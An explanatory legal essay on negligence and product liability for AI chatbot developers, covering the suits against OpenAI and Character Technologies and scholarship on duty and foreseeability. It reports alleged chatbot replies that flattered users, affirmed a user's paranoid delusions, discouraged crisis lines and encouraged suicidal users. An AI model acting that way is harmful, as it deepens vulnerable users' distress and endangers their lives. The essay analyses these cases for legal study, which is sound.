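# What reasonable care against foreseeable harm to users requires of a general-purpose AI developer

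## What negligence law asks, and why it now reaches chatbot developers

Under the American tort law of negligence, a person or company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm that follows. Courts have long applied this rule to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. More recently, injured users and bereaved families have asked courts to apply it to chatbot developers.

*Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit in federal court in San Francisco, is one such case. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry. His estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman say that his mental health began to decline in 2018 and that he later turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for "consolation and advice". He spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The estate says ChatGPT affirmed his belief that people he knew were trying to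 kill him and told him he was not crazy. Fortune (2025) reported that in early August 2025 Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut.

If the case reaches a jury, jurors will have to decide what OpenAI should have done about a user like Soelberg. Perhaps it should have trained the model to agree less readily, or built software that could detect paranoia growing over months. The estate's lawyers say that ChatGPT should have urged him to seek professional help or ended the conversation, and that OpenAI had already built similar responses for other topics. No court has yet tested these allegations against evidence.

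### The four elements

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each to the civil standard of "more likely than not".

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given class of people. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that, by default, everyone in the United States has a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, so people who use the free version of a chatbot can invoke it too, although a contract can sometimes limit it. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and they can narrow it for policy reasons.

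Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the same circumstances. The test is objective, so a developer that meant well can still be in breach. A terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Courts draw on precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom to work out what reasonable care required, and the jury usually makes the final judgment.

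To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The *Lyons* complaint, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, attributes the deaths to Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT. That is not quite enough for a negligence claim, because the cause has to be OpenAI's carelessness. The estate needs to name a precaution that OpenAI unreasonably left out and show that Soelberg would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken it. The complaint also describes a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". The estate's lawyers can use that line to argue that he was exactly the kind of user who needed protection, while OpenAI can use it to argue that the deaths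 might have happened without a chatbot.

Damage means an actual injury. A developer that recklessly releases a model but injures nobody owes no compensation in negligence. Death and bodily injury qualify, but the duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm is narrower. This matters in the ChatGPT litigation because some of the plaintiffs are suing over their own psychological harm.

### The claims that plaintiffs bring beside negligence

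Lawyers rarely plead negligence alone. Soelberg's estate also brings claims for strict liability, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death and survival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A wrongful-death claim compensates the relatives for their own loss, and a survival claim carries on the claim the dead person would have had, so neither is a separate theory of fault.

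The main alternative to negligence is strict product liability, under which the plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. For a chatbot the most likely defect is a design defect, a flaw in the design itself rather than in one badly made unit. California courts use two tests for design defects, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The *Lyons* complaint follows that wording closely, arguing that no "reasonable consumer" would expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions". Under the second, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, taking into account the cost and feasibility of a safer design. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design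 caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design, whereas in negligence the plaintiff has to prove carelessness.

Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. Plaintiffs can plead it as strict liability or negligence, and either claim depends largely on what the maker could have known at the time.

These claims overlap more than their names suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of standards, some stricter than negligence and some close to it, with the balance varying from state to state. The same evidence can also support more than one claim. An internal test showing that GPT-4o affirmed delusions would help prove that the design was unsafe, that OpenAI knew of a risk it should have disclosed, and that releasing the model without a fix was careless.

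Strict liability applies only if a chatbot is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software, and the most common answer was that software is a product only when it comes inside a physical one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its California filings (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). If the California courts agree, the strict liability claims could fail, and plaintiffs would rely much more on ordinary negligence, which covers careless services as well as careless manufacturing.

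Even then, plaintiffs would have to frame their negligence claims carefully. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial court dismissed a negligent *design* claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. That same year, the federal judge handling a large group of social media cases instead considered separately whether each challenged feature was a product. Lawyers suing chatbot developers therefore have good reason to challenge particular features, such as memory, rather than the chatbot as a whole.

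National Law Review raises another difficulty for design claims, which is that it may be hard to point to the flawed part of a language model and describe a better one. Nobody programs the model's individual replies, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This objection has some force against a claim about a single sentence, but much less against a claim about how a chatbot tends to behave over months, because the developer makes deliberate choices that shape those tendencies.

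### How a developer makes and serves a model

A general-purpose language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer cuts an enormous amount of text into word fragments called tokens and runs them through the model. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text, from a medical leaflet to a thread on a conspiracy forum, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. At this stage the developer shapes the model mainly by choosing which text to collect and which to leave out.

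Post-training turns the model into something that answers people. The developer typically starts by training it on sample conversations. People or other models then score its answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. During this stage, the developer decides what a good reply looks like when, for example, a user writes that his mother is spying on him. Post-training can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, since people often give higher scores to answers that please them. Before release, the developer can test the finished model and hold it back if the results are bad.

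Other controls are outside the model's parameters. System instructions are directions to the model that the developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. The developer can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. Filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply. They can block a reply or trigger a crisis referral, which is a recommendation that a user at risk contact a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust.

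A developer that runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, also decides who may open an account, what warnings appear, and whether the system remembers earlier conversations. Memory generally works by storing notes or past messages and adding them to the model's input in later conversations, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Soelberg's estate blames both sycophancy and memory for deepening his psychosis. OpenAI could have addressed sycophancy mostly in post-training, and memory by changing or switching off a feature of the app. The company that runs the app can also look for signs of harm in real use and change the product in response.

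Many people use a model through a product built by another company, called a deployer. The deployer usually pays to send text to the developer's servers and receive replies. It writes the system instructions, designs the interface and knows its customers. The developer still controls the model and any filters on its servers, and can set conditions of use or cut the deployer off, but it may know very little about the user. Some developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download. After that, they cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, so most of the care they can take has to come before publication.

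### Where the lawsuits stand in December 2026

The largest group of cases is in California's state courts. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked for eight suits against OpenAI to be coordinated under one judge. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on February 3, 2026, by which time it covered twelve suits. The group is officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Soelberg's mother. The order also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, and in the meantime barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

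The group has since grown quickly, to 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman as of December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which described the product-or-service dispute as a central question in them. The family in that report is suing over exchanges a 15-year-old boy had with ChatGPT in March and April 2026, months after the first of these complaints reached OpenAI. Courts judge care by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time, so the company may find it harder to call such a harm unexpected in 2026 than in 2024.

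*Lyons* is proceeding separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court over the same events. It relied on *Colorado River*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that allows a federal court to give way to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions and violence in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused her son's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim, for instance, depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and it might have known about one of these risks but not the other.

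Other federal suits come from people who were not users. In April 2026, families of people hurt or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco, and people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more on September 2 (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

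State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A federal judge had by then sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so nine state courts may consider similar claims in parallel. The eight October suits chiefly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and proving that is different from proving that it failed to take care.

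When a defendant in one of these cases moves to dismiss a complaint as legally insufficient, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then allow the plaintiff to recover. If so, the case goes on. The ruling can settle a point of law, at least for that stage of the case, but it does not establish that the chatbot wrote what the plaintiff says it wrote, that the developer was careless, or that carelessness caused a death. The *Lyons* order decided even less. Hagens Berman's website accurately lists it under "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but OpenAI's motion was about which court should go first, and Seeborg did not rule on whether the negligence claim was sound.

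Surviving a motion to dismiss still matters a great deal in practice, because it opens the way to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that companies can face broad discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they eventually win. After discovery, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The case goes to trial only if that request fails. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment. The chatbot company Character.AI has already settled, as Stan noted in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family without any ruling on what the developer should have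 done.

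## Whether a developer owes users a duty of care

A judge can end a negligence case before either side has produced evidence by finding that the developer owed its users no duty of care. But under section 7 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, anyone whose conduct "creates a risk of physical harm" ordinarily owes reasonable care. A court can make an exception for a whole class of cases only if it names a principle or policy that justifies one. A developer that denies any duty therefore has to explain why courts should treat chatbots differently from cars, ladders and most other things that can hurt people.

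### California's general duty

In California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are, section 1714 of the Civil Code has since 1872 made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest had cut his hand on a cracked bathroom tap. His host knew about the crack and had not warned him. The California Supreme Court applied the statute, dropped the older rule that gave a social guest less protection than a customer, and listed the considerations that could justify an exception to the general duty.

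Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, sorted those considerations into two groups, foreseeability and policy. The first covers whether defendants could foresee this kind of harm, how certain the injury is, and how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct. The second covers moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the community, and the availability of insurance. Courts apply these considerations to a category of conduct rather than to one defendant, so the result may depend a good deal on how a judge words the category. A suicide looks like a remote consequence of offering the public a program that writes text, but much less remote if the category is offering a chatbot that encourages suicidal users.

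A court can decline to impose a duty on policy grounds even when the harm is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman said she had caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had caught it at work. The California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee such infections, but it refused to impose a duty because the burden on employers and the public would be too great. OpenAI could make a similar argument about a service with so many users, but the argument would be weaker because OpenAI can retrain its model, while an employer cannot change a virus. Groban also repeated an earlier ruling that the most relevant burden is the cost of taking ordinary care, not the cost of paying damages for failing to take it.

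A developer has a better argument when the plaintiff claims only that it failed to help. The general duty applies to defendants that created a risk or made the plaintiff's position worse, and Americans usually have no duty to rescue strangers. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional. If a user mentioned suicide and ChatGPT changed the subject, OpenAI could rely on *Nally*.

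The current plaintiffs allege much more than a failure to help. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* say that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about Shamblin's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to give him validation and guidance that increased the risk. The wording of a complaint therefore matters, because a missing crisis referral is easier to sue over when it is presented as one part of a conversation that did harm.

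### Products that are not defective

Chatbot developers are likely to cite *Gilead*, a drug case. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF, which the plaintiffs blamed for kidney, bone and tooth injuries. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had been developing a safer version, TAF, and shelved it in 2004 to protect its profits, delaying its release until 2015. Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer. By 2004 it had compared the two drugs in people only once, in a 14-day trial with 30 subjects.

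On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled six to one for Gilead, ending thousands of negligence claims, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules*. The court held that a drug manufacturer owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell a supposedly safer one. Justice Groban reasoned that a company cannot reliably know early in a new drug's development that it is safer, and that the patients' injuries depended on later trials, the regulator's approval and doctors' choices. He also worried that companies would stop studying backup drugs if plaintiffs could use the early results against them.

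The court doubted that a manufacturer could ever be liable in negligence for a product without a defect, but it did not decide the question. It also did not decide whether its exception covers other industries. Chief Justice Guerrero, who agreed only with the result, would have held that a plaintiff must always prove a defect. Justice Evans dissented, accusing the majority of giving drug companies "sweeping immunity".

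For now, *Gilead* mainly weakens claims by plaintiffs who accept that a model was good enough when it was released but complain that a safer successor came too late. The families suing OpenAI allege that GPT-4o itself was dangerous, which is an ordinary defect claim. OpenAI would also find it awkward to rely on the defect requirement, which comes from product liability law, while insisting that ChatGPT is a service. The court's point about remoteness applies poorly to chatbots, because a developer can rewrite its system instructions without a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription.

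### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was one of the first rulings on whether a chatbot developer owes its users a duty of care. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Judge Anne Conway was deciding motions to dismiss, so she took the facts from the complaint.

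Sewell Setzer III, 14, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which sent him romantic and sexual messages. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was causing them. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen what it would think if he came home right now. It answered "please do my sweet king", and moments later he killed himself.

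His mother, Megan Garcia, argued first that the company had a special relationship with her son. In Florida, a defendant that takes custody of someone, as a hospital does with a patient, can acquire a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app like physical custody.

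Her broader argument succeeded. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a defendant owes a duty if its activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and a later Florida case also requires that the defendant be in a position to control the risk. According to the complaint, Google employees warned while the app's founders still worked there that users might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Conway held that by releasing Character.AI the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

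Other courts may not follow Conway. Sayidali points out in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that Florida's "zone of risk" test sets a low threshold and that other states define foreseeability differently. California's courts would also work through the policy considerations in *Rowland*, which Conway had no reason to do. Still, her reasoning is close to section 7 of the Restatement, and it did not require the company to have foreseen what would happen to one particular boy.

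The strict liability claims raised the separate question of whether Character.AI was a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so Conway allowed these claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and human mannerisms such as "Uhm" and a display that imitated typing. She cited as precedent a Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff. The trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff objected to the app distracting the driver, not to any idea expressed in it.

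The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is itself a form of expression. He is at least partly right, because a chatbot that claims to be human does so entirely through what it writes. Whether an app has an age check, however, doesn't depend on what its chatbots write. Goldman also wrote that the First Amendment categorically forbids governments to require age checks, so an app without one could never be defective, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

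No jury or appeals court tested Conway's conclusions in *Garcia*. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Character Technologies and Google had agreed by January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones.

### Speech, books and Section 230

Developers' most far-reaching defense is the First Amendment. In *Garcia* the defendants argued that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves moderation to a language model. The defendants also compared their chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway thought they had not explained what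 the two had in common.

Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. His argument is stronger here, because if chatbot output had no protection at all as speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor.

But a developer can owe a duty even if the output is speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it.

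A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, partly because Osbourne had not been interacting live with a particular listener. A chatbot adjusts each reply to what a particular person has just written, so in this respect the ChatGPT cases look more like *Weirum*. OpenAI can answer that nobody there chose ChatGPT's words, whereas a disc jockey chose his own. The argument is now before a federal court in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow contends that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

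Older cases about books are another obstacle to finding a duty of care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their strict liability claim because product liability law covers the physical book, not the ideas in it. It also rejected their negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. Other courts have rejected claims by families who blamed Dungeons & Dragons or violent video games for a death.

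If ChatGPT gave a user bad advice about mushrooms, OpenAI would cite *Winter*. But Putnam had bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. OpenAI trains the model that writes the advice, and can test how often its advice about mushrooms is wrong. The *Winter* court also accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. People use a general-purpose chatbot sometimes as a tool and sometimes as something to read, so a court may have to look at what the user was doing with it.

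The third defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has defeated many suits over what users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Daily Journal in 2025 that it does not help OpenAI, because OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output. A developer could respond that a model recombines text that other people wrote and follows the user's prompts. But the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The response might work for a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word, but it seems unlikely to work for one that composes a new message telling a user that his mother is plotting against him.

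Some claims avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who had died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the claim concerned Snap's design of its own product and did not depend on anything a user had posted. Plaintiffs can similarly describe a chatbot's memory, or its lack of an age check, as a design choice.

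### When another company builds the product

*Garcia* also involved Google, a company further up the supply chain. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on a chatbot model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started their own company. According to the complaint, the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and Google later provided the computing services needed to run the app.

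Under Florida law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the component into a product and doing so made the product defective. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough against Google on this basis. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, partly because Google had tailored its services to the startup.

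Goldman worried that any company letting others build on its model could become strictly liable for whatever they built. The ruling is narrower, because it rested on Google's alleged involvement in this particular product. A developer that sells standard access to thousands of customers is in a different position, though a supplier can be liable for a defective component even if it did not help integrate it. Sayidali suggests that suppliers build safety features into their models, or make certain tests and filters a condition of using them in consumer products.

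In negligence law, the developer and the deployer can both owe care to the same user, and what each has to do depends largely on what it controls and knows. Suppose a startup rents a model for a companion app aimed at teenagers. If the startup instructs the model to play a jealous lover, the startup bears most of the blame. If the model stops giving crisis referrals after a hundred messages in every app that uses it, the developer is the one that can retrain it. Neither company could blame the model itself in California, where Ramakrishnan notes that a 2025 statute prohibits defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

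A developer can sometimes rely on the deployer to pass on warnings. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by warning a knowledgeable buyer, if it reasonably relies on the buyer to tell them. That argument would be more convincing for a developer whose deployer is a hospital group with its own safety staff than for one whose deployer is two people with a new app.

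A developer that publishes a model's parameters, usually called its weights, can no longer filter replies or cut off a careless deployer. It could argue that someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards is an independent actor, and that any later injury is too remote from the release. But the developer had full control until it published and could foresee that some people would remove the safeguards, so its duty would attach to the decision to publish. Conway's remark about public technology offers the developer limited protection, because she was discussing similar technology, whereas published weights are a working copy of the model. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability may not cover many open releases, because they involve no commercial sale, but negligence can.

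### Whether strict liability would suit these models better

Scholars disagree about whether negligence should be the main rule for AI developers. Ramakrishnan defends it, noting that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers under existing law. His main argument is that strict liability could discourage useful features because developers are not paid for all the benefits they provide. For example, a model that explains drug interactions might prevent many poisonings and contribute to a few. A strictly liable developer would pay for the poisonings its model contributed to but receive nothing for most of those it prevented, so it might withhold the feature even though people are better off with it. In a negligence case, the benefits count in the developer's favor. Negligence also covers harms that do not come from selling anything, such as those from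 a model that a company uses internally or fails to protect from theft.

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and punitive damages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. He worries that negligence cases usually depend on whether the developer skipped a known precaution. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, a developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model anyway and leave the victims with the loss. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay, which would give it more reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

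Catherine Sharkey earlier defended product liability as a framework for AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, she and Kenneth Abraham would now sort harms into groups, applying negligence to some and product liability, strict liability or no liability to others.

Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps. If a carelessly built chatbot defrauds a customer, or distresses a child with sexual messages, the victim may have no claim, because the duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm is narrow. He proposes that courts extend this duty to cases in which the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Proving carelessness can also be expensive, so he would let juries infer it from a plain malfunction alone, such as a model telling a psychotic user that his delusions are true.

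With that second change, negligence would come fairly close to strict product liability for the worst chatbot conversations. The two would differ mostly on harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. That difference matters a great deal for the catastrophic risks Weil discusses, but less for the suits against OpenAI, where the plaintiffs say the company chose not to use precautions it already had.

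Ramakrishnan sees a deeper problem that no liability rule would solve. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to study them. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly.

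## When harm to a user counts as foreseeable

A developer has to guard only against harm that a reasonable developer would have anticipated at the time. Jurors have to judge this without hindsight, which is hard once they know that somebody died.

### Where foreseeability enters a case

Foreseeability comes up three times in a negligence case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. To decide whether the defendant breached that duty, jurors ask how likely and how serious the harm would have looked in advance, and what precautions were available. They consider foreseeability again when deciding the scope of liability, which American courts usually call proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless.

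In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) illustrates breach with an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each took the same risks with other people's safety, although the damages will be very different.

Courts have argued for a century about how much of the foreseeability question a judge should decide. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she stood. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, and that whether the harm was too remote was a question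 for the jury. Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have since removed foreseeability from the duty question, but that most states have kept it and New York's judges look closely at the facts of each case.

In every state a lot depends on how generally the lawyers describe the harm.

### One death described two ways

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, quotes many of Alice's exchanges with ChatGPT. Its claims are allegations, and the family's lawyers chose which messages to quote.

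The general type of harm here was self-harm after long, distressed conversations with a chatbot. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had little basis for calling that unexpected.

The lawyers give the following account. Carrier started using ChatGPT in November 2023 for computer problems. In March 2024 she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and it recommended a trusted person, a helpline and therapy. GPT-4o became her usual model after its release that May. In January 2025, after a breakup, she wrote that she wanted to cut herself, and it encouraged her to seek human contact. On April 17 she asked about methods of suicide. On June 1 she wrote that she was "pondering different ways" to kill herself, and GPT-4o offered to be the person who would "sit in the darkness" with her. That summer she also asked about taking a dangerous amount of an antipsychotic drug. When she did not want to call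 a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed with her and wrote that such lines could "feel downright dangerous". Hours before her death, it responded to her despair by saying it would "probably feel the same thing".

Nobody could have predicted that sequence, and OpenAI's lawyers could add that the same product had given her sound advice for about a year. But the details also help her mother's case, because each message was another warning about one particular user. A plaintiff may therefore want the judge to consider duty in general terms, and the jury to read the whole conversation when it considers breach.

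Suicide raises a further problem at the last stage. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who negligently harms another person's mental health is not liable for a suicide the victim could have resisted, because the victim's own decision intervenes. They may be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. The family's best answer is probably that the risk of self-harm is what made the chatbot's design careless, so suicide can't be too remote a result of that design.

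### Abungu's case for asking about categories

Abungu expects developers to argue that they could not foresee an injury because nobody can trace how a neural network arrives at its output. Other scholars have taken this argument seriously. Yavar Bathaee, for instance, asked how a reasonable person could be expected to predict what a model's own builders cannot.

Abungu replies that the opacity comes from the builders' design choices. Engineers specify a system's inputs and intended outputs and leave the rest open. Developers of large models, for example, set an objective and let training find the parameters, because the result outperforms rules a person could read. He argues that developers who chose performance over predictability should not be able to use unpredictability as a defense. He compares this with cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct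 had left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its carelessness was not the cause.

Developers could object that they spend heavily on research into how models work, and that the whole industry builds them this way. Abungu answers that companies still put performance first, and that courts have often found an industry's normal practice careless.

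He overstates the choice in one respect, by listing decision trees and rule-based systems as alternatives. Nobody knows how to build anything like ChatGPT out of those, so the real alternative to an opaque chatbot was no chatbot. His conclusion may not need the argument, because a developer can measure how often a model encourages self-harm without understanding why, much as a drug company can count side effects before anyone has explained them.

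Abungu proposes that judges decide whether a developer owes a duty by asking whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable. They would treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous AI agent may injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list and the patient dies. In New York, the developer could try to end the case early by arguing that nobody could have anticipated that scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go on, and the developer would make its argument to the jury as part of the dispute over breach and proximate cause.

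He limits the proposal to personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, so a court would have to extend it to ordinary chatbot conversations. It would also change little in California and Florida, where most of the chatbot suits are. California's courts already apply the *Rowland* considerations to categories of conduct, and Florida's ask whether conduct creates a generalized risk.

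### Weil, Herbosch and the worry that everything becomes foreseeable

According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, also wants courts to ask at the proximate cause stage whether the general risk was foreseeable. In a podcast interview, *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that the way a system failed can be evidence of what its developers knew or should have known when they released it. He added that jurors should not read too much into it, because the developers did not know the system would fail in that particular way. He was discussing how juries might estimate the risk of a much larger disaster, but the caution applies equally to a single death.

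A broad view of foreseeability would not satisfy Weil, because plaintiffs would still have to prove negligence. He names that requirement as one of two main shortcomings of current law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate. He notes that negligence has only ever required a category of harm to be foreseeable, and he suspects that much of the concern about AI comes from treating the technology as more exceptional than it is. He is writing here mainly about companies that deploy AI systems. He argues that current systems perform specific tasks, so their likely harms are easy to name, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. This argument applies much better to a program that reads tumor scans than to ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan points out that the range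 of foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose model is "vast", which makes any one misuse harder to anticipate. Herbosch accepts that more autonomous systems could one day make even the category of harm unpredictable.

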